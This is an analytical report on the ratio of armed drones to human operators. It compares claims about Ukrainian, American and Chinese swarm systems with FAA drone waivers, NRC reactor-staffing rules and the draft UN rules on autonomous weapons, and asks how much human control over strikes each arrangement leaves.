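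The available flight evidence is for a lower ratio. BriefGlance's *Air Force's Drone Wingman Takes Flight with Autonodyne Software* describes a test in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to give tasks to one MQ-20 drone. This test cannot show how the pilot's workload would grow with more drones, although the article presents the technology as letting one pilot command a swarm.

A 1:2 ratio also leaves a fighter pilot with less spare time than an operator on the ground, because the pilot has an aircraft to fly and may be under attack. If that work alone takes 50 percent of the pilot's time and each drone takes 10 percent, two drones bring the pilot to the 70 percent warning level. An operator on the ground with no other work would reach it with seven. A single ratio for both jobs would be too loose for the pilot or needlessly strict for the operator on the ground.

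An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that developers must design the teamwork between pilot and drone along with the rest of the drone's software, because they cannot add it after the aircraft enter service. It recommends existing formations of crewed aircraft as a model, which seems sensible for dividing tasks and agreeing on procedures. The model fits attacks less well, because a human wingman can judge a target independently. If a drone has to ask the lead pilot to approve each strike, it will take more of that pilot's attention than a human wingman would.

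### Swarmer's scout and bombers

Militaries have already used small swarms in combat. The Straits Times credits the Israel Defense Forces with the first, used in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups firing rockets. It is unclear how those drones communicated, so they may have been closer to what Verbruggen calls a proto-swarm. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, now Ukraine's defence minister, announced that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of that year.

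One of these companies, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when one operator controlled three drones, a scout and two bombers. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attack it automatically.

A person therefore finds the target, and choosing it appears to count as approving the strike. It is unclear whether the operator has to confirm the attack again before the bombs fall. That could matter if, for example, a civilian car stops beside the target while the bombers are on their way. The operator could then prevent the attack only if still watching through the scout and able to call the bombers off.

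The 1:3 ratio includes only the person controlling the drones. Someone also has to prepare, launch and recover them, so the whole team is probably larger.

Swarmer says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones, but that does not mean one person has supervised 25 in combat. The meaning of such a ratio would also depend on the mix of drones. With one scout and 24 bombers, the operator has one camera view to study, and each decision can send many weapons at once. With ten scouts and 15 bombers, the operator has ten places to watch, which is more like the separate scenes that most of the Israeli operators could not handle with only three drones.

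### Pasika's drones in waiting

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, has introduced a system called Pasika (Ukrainian for "apiary"). It manages communications, navigation and route planning for first-person-view drones, small attack drones that a pilot normally steers using an onboard camera. According to The Straits Times, Pasika's drones fly to a chosen area by themselves and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they get an order to strike targets the operator has identified.

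With Pasika, a person both finds the target and orders the strike. If the operator is slow or distracted, the drones keep circling instead of attacking. The published description gives neither the number of drones per operator nor the size of the team, so there is no ratio to compare with Swarmer's.

A soldier with the call sign Samosud, from the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, says Pasika has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that individual drones might have been too slow to stop. One user's praise is weak evidence, but the explanation makes sense because the drones are already near the battlefield when an assault begins, and the operator doesn't have to launch and steer them one at a time.

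The operator can still become the bottleneck, because small drones have limited batteries. If ten drones could circle for another ten minutes, and the operator needed 90 seconds to identify each target and give the order, only six drones would get their orders in time. The other four would have to leave or land before the operator reached them. The operator would therefore have a strong incentive to spend less than 90 seconds on each target, even though the system never forces a decision.

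### Sharing out targets automatically

In other systems, the operator chooses a target and software decides which drone attacks it. In January 2026 the US Department of War released a video from a programme called Swarm Forge, in which several small drones hit targets in quick succession. The drones used the American company Auterion's swarming software, Nemyx, which handles everything after the operator selects a target.

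Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion, says the drones communicate so that they can attack targets in order of priority. If one drone is lost, another takes over its target. The operator's approval therefore applies to the target, whichever drone attacks it. This is reasonable if the second drone attacks the same object, but less so if it arrives several minutes later, when a vehicle may have moved and another may have taken its place.

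Dividing targets among weapons is an old function. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago, and crews can fire it in salvoes, with the first missile attacking the highest-priority target and the second taking the next. Russia's V2U attack drones do something similar with coloured wings. A red drone might have the most important target and an orange one the second. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one in front may attack out of turn, and the drones behind will follow its mistake. An operator who has approved a list of targets may then have trouble predicting which drone will attack which.

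Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, wants to automate more of the operator's work. Its next goals include automating target detection and identification, bombing, take-off and landing. Drones that could do all of this would carry out a whole mission with minimal human supervision. The operator might then have no part in finding the target or approving the individual strike.

Technical limits also keep Ukrainian swarms small for now. Some analysts in Ukraine expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because the radio networks that the drones use to share data are hard to expand. If engineers solve that problem, swarms may grow quickly without any improvement in the operator's ability to judge targets.

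The number of drones in an attack does not show how many each operator supervised. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes on 13 March 2026 that used 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests only that swarms may have played a role. The strikes could have had one operator for every drone, or far fewer.

### China's Atlas and its 96 drones

The highest ratio claimed for an armed system comes from China. On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas and claimed that it lets one person control an entire fleet. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, a launch vehicle called Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and a separate command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96, the load of two launchers.

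All public information about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts affiliated with the state. Nobody has independently verified any of it.

The footage shows three similar-looking targets in a strike zone. Atlas reportedly coordinated the reconnaissance, identified the command vehicle among them and launched drones to attack. In the footage, the drones lock on to their targets in flight and hit them.

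The demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, though it would be remarkable if it happened as described. A system that guessed would pick the right vehicle one time in three, and a broadcaster can choose which attempt to show. Three targets in a prepared strike zone are also much easier to tell apart than military vehicles among buses and ambulances. The figure of 96 is the number of drones the command vehicle can supposedly handle, so even accurate footage of this strike would not show that one person can supervise that many in a battle.

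The film leaves the human role unclear. A person presumably chose the strike zone and started the system. After Atlas identified the command vehicle, an operator may have had to approve the attack, had only a short time to veto it, or had no part in the decision. All three could look the same on television. The footage also does not show whether a person could have stopped the drones once they had locked on.

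The drones reportedly share information, keep formation and adjust to the wind without new instructions. Automating those tasks would save the operator a great deal of work without in itself reducing human control over the strike. But the film also credits the software with choosing which vehicle to destroy, and automating that choice would reduce human control.

Atlas can also reportedly attack air defences in several waves from different directions, or circle and watch one target before striking. Circling gives the operator time to check the target, but an attack in waves by 96 drones could leave one person to approve dozens of strikes in a few minutes.

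The count of one person leaves out the vehicle crews. A group of 96 drones would need two launchers and a command vehicle, and China has also shown a support vehicle for supplies and maintenance. If each of these four vehicles carried two people, a number invented for illustration, there would be eight people for 96 drones, or 12 drones per person. Most of these people would probably not see the targets, however, so the lower ratio would measure staffing more than human control.

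### The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, the Pentagon's planned software for directing mixed fleets, would translate plain English into detailed commands for the machines, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, publicly launched the project on 13 January 2026 in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). DAWG is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Companies had until 25 January to enter, and were eliminated if they failed any of a series of increasingly difficult rounds.

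The Pentagon reported progress on 19 November. Newsroom America, citing the Department of War, says the evaluation looked for software that can work with many types of vehicle and expand to larger fleets. The announcement links the project to a plan to use large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, one of the officials in charge, says the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

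The account of the announcement includes no ratio of drones to operators and does not identify who would approve a strike. According to ExecutiveGov, the companies' software went through live testing, and the department will publish results when the competition ends. Until then, the project is evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not of how many armed drones one person can supervise.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted to attack with greater speed and tempo. These aims conflict if the operator has to examine every target, because faster attacks leave less time for each one. Understanding the system is also not enough to control each strike, because under management by exception an operator can understand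 exactly what a drone is about to do and still be too late to stop it.

Another difficulty is that software could interpret a plain-language order in several ways. Donovan wanted commanders to state the effects they want, along with limits, timing and priorities. The order "Keep enemy vehicles off the bridge for the next hour" has a purpose, a place and a time limit, but the software could interpret it as an instruction to report vehicles, to warn the operator before each attack, or to destroy every vehicle it classifies as hostile. When the commander gives the order, nobody knows how many attacks will follow. With Pasika, by contrast, the operator identifies the targets before the drones attack.

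Constraints set by the operator could solve part of this problem. The drones have to stay within them, according to NextGen Defense. One constraint could require the operator's approval before every attack. The software would then have to apply that constraint reliably however the operator phrased the order, and a sentence that seems clear to a soldier under pressure may be ambiguous to the software.

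The intended users also differ from the people in earlier tests. Breaking Defense reports that the aim is for an ordinary service member, without special training, to give broad commands to a whole group. The two commanders in DARPA's exercises had helped develop their system for years and still became overloaded when robots blocked each other or the network failed. Orders in plain language may be easier to give, but someone without special training could find it harder to notice that the system has misunderstood or to recover when it fails.

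Project Agincourt, a new organisation with Strasiser as second in charge, is taking over the effort. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the project in September 2026 to prepare for a command for autonomous warfare. He said the Pentagon would test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat would provide more realistic evidence than printed tags, but it would be a poor place to discover how many drones are too many, because the operator's mistakes would harm civilians and soldiers.

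The French defence company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system meant to let drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

### How the claims compare

The table separates the number of drones from the operator's part in the attack.

| System | Claimed ratio | What the operator decides | Quality of evidence |
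|---|---|---|---|
| Predator multi-aircraft control | 1:4 at most, counting pilots | Flies the aircraft and attacks with one while the others circle; each has its own sensor operator | Flight tests support the basic ability; a simulation predicts overload in combat |
| Drone with an F-22 | 1:1 in the test | Gives the drone tasks by tablet; approval of strikes unclear | One flight test, in an article that makes broader claims |
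| Swarmer | 1:3 in combat; tests with up to 25 drones | Finds the target; the bombers attack it automatically | Press reports and the company's own statements |
| Pasika | Not stated | Identifies the targets and orders the strikes | A press report and one soldier's account |
| Nemyx | Several drones, no exact number | Selects the target | A government video and the company's description |
| Atlas | 1:96 | Unclear after the start of the mission | State television, with no independent verification |
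| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Not stated | Sets goals and limits; approval of strikes unclear | Official statements; test results not yet public |

The evidence is weakest for the highest ratio, 96 Atlas drones to one operator, because the only public support for it is a broadcaster's statement that it is possible. The Air Force flew four Predators with one pilot, but even for that arrangement, the most detailed prediction about combat came from a simulation.

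The operator's role in choosing targets also matters more than whether there are three drones or 25. With Swarmer, Pasika and Nemyx, adding drones doesn't necessarily give the operator more decisions to make if the drones attack targets that a person has already chosen. If the software chooses the targets, as the Atlas footage suggests it does, one order from one operator could lead to as many strikes as there are drones.

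## Civil rules that already limit how many machines one person may run

An American surveyor needs a regulator's permission to fly two small drones at once, while a state broadcaster can claim without proof that one person commands 96 armed drones. A similar rule sets how many operators a nuclear power plant needs for each reactor. Regulators in both industries have had to decide how many machines one person may run, what evidence would justify more, and how to enforce the limit.

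### One pilot, one drone

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil flying in the United States. Its Part 107, published in the government's online eCFR as *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds. Section 107.35 amounts to a ratio cap of 1:1. A person may not fly, be the pilot in command of, or act as visual observer (a lookout who helps the pilot) for more than one drone at a time.

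The cap limits the number of aircraft, regardless of the pilot's workload. A pilot who sends two drones along pre-programmed routes breaks the rule even if neither needs attention. The cap also applies when the pilot commands the drones as a group. Tempest Droneworx's *New Air Traffic Control*, a report on the FAA's website, describes swarms as a common way to operate several small drones, but the pilot of a swarm still needs a waiver.

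The FAA may grant a waiver if it finds that the proposed flights can be safe. The applicant must describe the whole operation and justify that conclusion. The FAA can add any limits it considers necessary, and the waiver holder must comply with them. The FAA has wide discretion because the waiver provisions contain no workload test and no maximum number of drones.

Part 107 also lists the rules the FAA can waive, including the limit of one drone and the requirement to keep it in sight. The list does not include the duties to allow inspections and report accidents, or the rule that makes a designated pilot directly responsible for the flight. A pilot with a waiver for four drones therefore remains responsible for all four and must still be able to direct each one.

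### From one drone to four

In September 2025 the FAA allowed the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department to have one pilot oversee up to four drones at once, according to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by Skydio, which makes the drones. (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight".) The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA then created a simpler process for public safety agencies and approved 12 more police and sheriff's departments, including those of New York City and San Francisco.

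According to Skydio, applicants must explain how a pilot can supervise several aircraft without making the flights less safe. Skydio's argument relies on its software, which steers each drone around buildings and brings it back if its battery runs low or it loses its connection. The pilot can also pause, lower or recall all the drones with one click. Skydio's article is evidence that the FAA accepted this argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is right, because Skydio sells the software and gives no measurements of pilots' workload.

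The approvals also limit the harm an overloaded pilot could do. They build on earlier approvals for single drones, which typically keep flights below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. The drones pick up the position signals that many aircraft broadcast. A collision with an aircraft is therefore unlikely even if the pilot loses track of one drone. An attack lacks this safety margin because an armed drone has to go where its target is.

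The limit of four covers very different jobs. In one of Skydio's examples, a second drone flies out to replace one whose battery is low, so the pilot has only one scene to watch. In another, the pilot supervises four patrols, possibly at different sites. The Israeli studies of surveillance drones suggest that supervising four patrols is much harder.

Skydio does not say which regulation these approvals come under. More than 1,100 public safety organisations hold waivers to fly single drones out of sight under Part 91, the general rules for flying aircraft, so the FAA may have granted these approvals under Part 91 instead of Part 107.

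Waivers may also become easier to get. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists an improved Part 107 waiver process that uses AI. If the FAA routinely grants waivers for four drones, four will become the practical limit for many operators, even though the regulation still sets the limit at one.

### Moving responsibility from the pilot to the company

On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, a company that showed its systems meet safety standards could fly in many places without asking for permission each time. Pilots would no longer need a traditional pilot's certificate, and the company would be responsible for training them.

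DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls this a corporate responsibility model. The company would have to keep detailed records and make sure its staff are qualified and fit for duty. The law firm's list of duties does not include a maximum number of drones per person. Presumably, the company would choose its own ratio and have to show that it is safe.

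A good argument for making the company responsible is that it decides how many people work each shift, while a pilot supervising ten drones cannot add staff. But the company also saves money by using fewer pilots, and it may be harder to hold any individual to account if something goes wrong. The same choice about who is responsible arises in an armed force, where a commander decides how many drones each operator supervises, but the operator is the one who misses the chance to veto a strike.

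The final version of Part 108 is late. An executive order required it by 1 February 2026, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Harrison (2026), *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the FAA sent it to the White House for review on 10 July, when its substance was not yet public. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* describes the rule as still under review and reports that Congress separately gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, has said the final rule will be very close to what is already public. Until it takes effect, an operator still needs the FAA's specific approval to fly more than one drone per pilot.

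### Why NASA researchers doubted that four could become ten

NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology have studied how many aircraft one person can monitor, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. They began with real flights in which five drones simultaneously took off, flew loops and arrived at a simulated airport for air taxis, but each supervisor monitored only one drone. In later simulations, supervisors monitored several aircraft, apparently up to four, and commented on the task and the display.

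The supervisors consistently reported that they could not monitor several aircraft at once and could deal with only one problem at a time. They wanted the software to handle the routine parts of the flight so they would be free for emergencies. Four aircraft were therefore manageable only if most of them needed no help.

For ten aircraft, the researchers showed supervisors still pictures of what the screen might look like. The amount of information worried the supervisors, who expected their attention to suffer. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. A supervisor can look at each of four aircraft in turn, but with ten would presumably depend on the software to flag which one needs attention, and would know little about the others.

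Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the researchers' presentation, took the study to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because nobody in the study supervised ten moving aircraft, and much of the evidence about smaller numbers is the supervisors' opinions. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number of aircraft an operator can supervise depends on what the operator has to do.

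Another NASA centre, Ames, measured performance directly. For *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 active-duty drone pilots fly simulated Reapers. Each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions, with one, three and five aircraft. The pilots sent the aircraft to circle over set areas and twice per session searched a video feed for something specific, such as a crashed aircraft. They also had to avoid other air traffic six times per session.

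On average, the pilots began to steer away 12.1 seconds after an alert with one aircraft, 15.0 seconds with three and 15.2 seconds with five. They were much slower when two aircraft were in trouble at once, taking about 30 seconds to respond for the second. That was twice as long as when an aircraft they were not watching was the only one in trouble. The pilots had time for this in the experiment, but the most urgent alerts meant an aircraft was within 25 seconds of coming too close to another.

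The pilots generally kept their aircraft at a safe distance from other traffic even with five, but they carried out their missions much less efficiently. A civil regulator can accept that result because the operator loses only time and money. An armed drone's mission includes finding out who is at the target, and a ratio of 1:5 could pass a flight safety test while leaving the pilot too little time to identify those people.

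Other NASA-funded work suggests that a single number is a poor guide. Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* reports that communication demands affected workload more than the number of aircraft did in one set of drone operations. The working group that discussed this result is developing simulations of when operators would have to step in. Companies could run these simulations thousands of times before applying to the FAA, so applicants would have a common way to justify a ratio of aircraft to operators.

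### Twelve reactors in one control room

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, limits the ratio of machines to people by setting a minimum number of people. It adopted the rule in July 1983 in response to the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. A plant must have a licensed operator at the controls for each reactor that contains fuel, and the rule's staffing table does not cover more than two reactors run from one control room.

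NuScale Power, a company in Oregon, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and one control room. The existing rule would have required up to 12 operators at the controls. The company proposed six in 2015 and later three.

| Arrangement | Reactors | Licensed operators | Reactors per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-reactor plant, as a footnote to the existing rule suggests | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
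| One operator at the controls of each NuScale reactor | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| NuScale's first proposal | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| NuScale's second proposal | 12 | 3 | 4 |

To justify six operators, NuScale put two crews through three demanding scenarios in a simulated control room in August 2016. The trials took two weeks, and the NRC audited one of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC accepted the result and later wrote the crew of six into its regulation for the design, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). A plant that uses the certified design with six operators therefore needs no exemption.

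NuScale then ran new trials with three operators, and the NRC accepted the three-operator plan in May 2021, while the regulation with six was still a proposal. *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) includes the NRC's evaluation. Two crews again faced three scenarios, all new. In one, a reactor core suffered damage that the crew could not prevent. In another, one reactor had a serious accident while a second also needed attention. In the third, something went wrong with all the reactors at once, and the crew had to shut each one down manually.

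The NRC mainly assessed whether the crews completed their required tasks in time. They completed all but one, an administrative task with no deadline that they sensibly put aside to deal with an emergency. The NRC also looked at workload and situation awareness, because an overloaded crew might barely get through the test and be unable to handle a further complication.

The operators rated their own workload on a NASA scale from 0 to 100. The averages for the three positions ranged from 10 to 28. The highest single score was 80, from a supervisor whose frustration was high in the scenario where the crew could not save the reactor. Situation awareness scores ranged from 90 to 100 percent and averaged 97 percent.

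These trials had weaknesses too. There were only six runs, with two crews and three scenarios, and NuScale chose the operators from participants in an earlier test of the control room. They also had 30 more hours of simulator training, though it covered only three of the 20 events in the test. All three operators were in the control room when each scenario began, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. But NuScale tested the whole crew under the worst conditions it could devise, and the regulator questioned the method and watched the recordings. No public claim about armed swarms is backed by evidence of that kind.

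### Why three operators were enough

The reactors' design probably mattered more than the crews' performance. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, says in its *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) that nobody has to act for 72 hours in the accidents the plant must be able to withstand.

In the fan-out formula, the neglect time in such an accident is at least three days. If all 12 reactors were in trouble and each needed two hours of work, one operator could attend to all of them in 24 hours, a third of the time available. But if 12 drones opened 30-second veto windows at the same moment and the operator needed ten seconds to check each target, the operator would get to three of them and the other nine would strike unchecked.

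The NRC accepts the smaller crew only if the plant's safety in those accidents does not depend on any action by the operators. In rarer and more severe accidents, there may be no more than two important actions for people to take, and a single operator must be able to recognise the need for each and carry it out from the control room. The plant must also keep the display features that the crews used, such as alarms that lead directly to the right instructions.

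A comparable condition for armed drones would rule out management by exception, because the operator would have to act in time to spare a civilian. The condition could allow a system like Pasika, whose drones circle until the operator orders a strike.

The NRC's approval also does not carry over automatically to a changed plant. NuScale was planning to raise the output of each reactor from 50 to 60 megawatts, and the NRC considered whether this could give the operators new tasks. If the conditions for the approval no longer hold, or the crew gets extra duties such as firefighting, the company has to evaluate the workload again. A cap on armed drones per operator could work the same way, with a new test whenever the software, the weapons or the operator's duties change.

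The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the crew of three but called it a major departure that could set "a strong precedent". It warned that operators might trust the computer display too much, and it wanted them to practise handling confusing partial failures as well as complete ones. DARPA's swarm commanders faced this kind of partial failure when their map kept working but was half a minute out of date.

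NuScale's plan also dropped the separate engineer who advises the crew during an emergency, a position the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island. The committee accepted this but recommended adding independent engineering expertise during the first start-up, until people had experience running several reactors together.

The plan has had little chance to be tested in practice. When the NRC approved a later NuScale design with larger reactors in 2025, the company was still looking for its first US customer, according to Utility Dive. Anyone who wants to use that design must still apply to build and operate a plant, according to Power Magazine. Anyone who wants to run a plant with only three operators must also apply for an exemption, because the regulation for the certified 12-reactor design requires six.

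### How the regulators enforce their limits

The two systems differ in detail but rely on similar tools.

| | Small civil drones | NuScale's reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FAA | The NRC |
| How an operator gets a higher ratio | A waiver, after describing the operation and showing that it can be safe | A regulation for the design, or an exemption, supported by simulator trials |
| Who is responsible | A designated pilot in command | The company that holds the licence, with a shift manager in charge on site |
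| Qualifications | The pilot needs an FAA certificate | Operators must pass an NRC examination that includes a simulator test |
| Checks | The FAA can inspect the drone, test the pilot and demand required records | The NRC audits the trials and reviews each application |
| Temporary exceptions | The pilot may break a rule as far as an in-flight emergency requires | The crew may be short of people for up to two hours after an unexpected absence |

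Drone pilots must also report an accident to the FAA within ten days if someone is seriously hurt or loses consciousness, or if it causes more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The FAA can then learn about problems its inspectors did not see.

Breaking these rules can bring penalties. Part 107 lets the FAA suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate for some drug and alcohol offences, and federal law allows it to fine pilots who break its operating rules. A reactor's operating licence requires a minimum crew, so a company that runs a plant with too few operators risks losing it.

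The drone limit is harder to check when the pilot is far from the drones. A police officer who finds a pilot in a field can count the drones overhead. If the pilot works in a command centre and the drones take off from rooftops across a city, only the software's records can show which pilot was supervising which drones. The FAA could make such records a condition of a waiver, since it may add any limits it considers necessary.

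### What armed forces have and what they lack

Armed forces already have some of these tools. They train and qualify their operators, put named commanders in charge and punish people who disobey orders. Their control stations can record who supervised which drone, as civil ones can. But they generally lack an independent body that can refuse permission. When the US Air Force planned to have one pilot fly four Predators, it wanted to use fewer pilots, and it also set the maximum and ran the tests itself.

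Armed forces also lack routine inspection by outsiders. The NRC published its reasoning about the three-person crew, with NuScale's trade secrets blacked out, so other experts can examine the argument. An armed force would probably keep most of the equivalent evidence secret, because an enemy that knew how many drones overload an operator could try to create that overload. An inspector with a security clearance could still review the tests, but the public and other states would find it hard to know whether the force respects its limit.

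Accident reporting would need a different trigger in war, because serious injury, which in civil flying means something has gone wrong, is often the purpose of a strike. The duty to report would have to apply to attacks on the wrong target or unexpected harm to civilians. The force might not find out about either, especially if the drone that could have filmed the result was the weapon and was destroyed in the strike.

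The exception for emergencies is the hardest part to copy. A civil drone pilot may break any rule in Part 107 to the extent needed to deal with an in-flight emergency. This barely weakens the limit because such emergencies are rare. In combat they are common, and an operator under attack could nearly always claim one. The two-hour allowance for an understaffed reactor crew is a safer model, because it covers only unexpected absences and requires the plant to start restoring the full crew immediately.

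## What the United Nations weapons talks would limit

Armed forces generally answer to no outside regulator, but states could limit the number of armed drones per operator by treaty. They have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing rules for autonomous weapons. A draft from December 2025 would restrict how much such a weapon may do on its own, but not how many weapons one person supervises.

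### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate agreements attached to the treaty, called protocols, cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Many states want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

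The convention's 128 member states gave the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding.

The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. This favours general wording over numbers, because states that disagree about how much human control is necessary can all accept the word "appropriate", but any of them might reject a specific ratio such as 1:4.

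### Which drones the talks cover

The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters, for example by telling it to look for tanks.

Drones under management by exception seem to meet this definition, since they strike if the operator does nothing. Drones that cannot strike until the operator approves each target seem to fall outside it, even if the operator has to approve a target every ten seconds and has stopped looking at the pictures.

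Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, clarified the definition on the last day of its September 2026 session. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that military personnel have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, and a class of targets from which the system picks. The definition covers systems that pick their own targets in this way.

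By implication, the proposed rules may not cover a weapon that can attack only targets a person has chosen. They would then probably not cover Pasika, whose drones circle until the operator orders a strike on an identified target. They would cover China's Atlas if it really can pick out a command vehicle by itself. This boundary is sensible for a treaty about machines that choose targets, but it leaves out cases where an operator formally makes every decision without having time to think about any of them.

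### The limit on scale

The clause closest to a cap is in the December draft's section on human judgement and control. Under it, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by restricting the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".

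The group's 2023 report had already called for limits on the types of targets and on the duration and scope of an operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December draft adds the number of engagements to these limits.

These limits make sense because an operator's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose an operator checks a stretch of road, sees only military vehicles and sends a system to attack tanks there. Twenty minutes later, a convoy of refugees may be using the same road. A short time limit and a small area reduce the chance of this happening. A limit on the number of engagements restricts how often the system can repeat a mistake, such as identifying tractors as tanks.

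The clause contains no figures, however, and the word "should" makes it weaker than the draft's prohibitions. It also does not make clear what a limit would apply to. The draft defines an autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons", so a swarm of 50 drones could count as one system or as 50. If the limit were ten engagements per system, the swarm could carry out ten attacks if it counted as one system, or 500 if it counted as 50. The draft does not define an engagement either.

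Other clauses deal more directly with the operator. States should provide displays that people can understand, train operators in what the weapon can and cannot do, and reduce automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They should also make sure the weapon can be deactivated in time or can disable itself. None of these clauses limits the number of drones per operator, the operator's workload or the time available for a decision.

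The draft's clause on testing may be the most promising for that purpose. Under it, states should test weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand their capabilities and limitations in expected use. If a force expects one person to supervise 20 drones, a realistic simulation ought to include one person doing so. But a force could test the drones' sensors thoroughly, never measure the operator's performance, and still claim to have followed the draft.

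### Why limiting scale does not limit the operator's load

The clause on scale restricts what the weapon does after someone activates it, not the operator's workload. A force can comply with strict limits on every weapon and still give one operator too many to supervise.

For example, a force might allow each drone two engagements within an hour, inside one square kilometre. That is a small operation by most standards, but an operator supervising 20 such drones could have 40 attacks to follow in that hour, in 20 different places. The draft would allow this as long as those responsible could still adequately anticipate and control the effects. The workload experiments are meant to measure whether they could, but the draft does not mention workload.

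Many engagements can also require few human decisions. If a ship's automatic defences shoot down 30 incoming missiles in a few minutes, with no civilian vessel nearby, the operator may have had only one real decision to make, which was whether to switch the system on.

Limits on scale can increase the operator's load. Suppose one operator supervises 12 drones that each attack once every ten minutes, and each drone may make three attacks before the operator has to review the situation for one minute. Each drone then needs a review every half hour, and the operator is busy 40 percent of the time. If a stricter rule requires a review after every attack, the 12 drones need 12 minutes of reviews every ten minutes. The operator will have to rush the reviews unless the force uses fewer drones or slows down the attacks.

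The stricter rule is still better for the people on the ground if the force adjusts to it, but a limit on scale alone does not make the force adjust.

### What happened to the clause in 2026

The draft changed several times before the group finished its work. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a revised version from 5 June, a draft final report from 7 July, another from 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

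Paragraph 36 of the July draft listed four measures on human judgement and control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, wanted to keep all four and warned in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that their level of detail "must not be lost". The draft had already lost a restriction from December that would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

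On 3 September, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch presented another version. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) garbles some paragraph numbers, but the order in which he presented the measures helps identify them. He described one as essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarification added to make it operational, and then turned to one with small wording changes. The first was probably the clause on scale, because that clause comes just before the one on changes to a weapon's mission parameters in the December draft. On the last day, Türkiye discussed mission parameters under paragraph 36(d), which suggests that the measures before it were still on the list.

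The group adopted its report during the night of 4 to 5 September, after more changes. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours" (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

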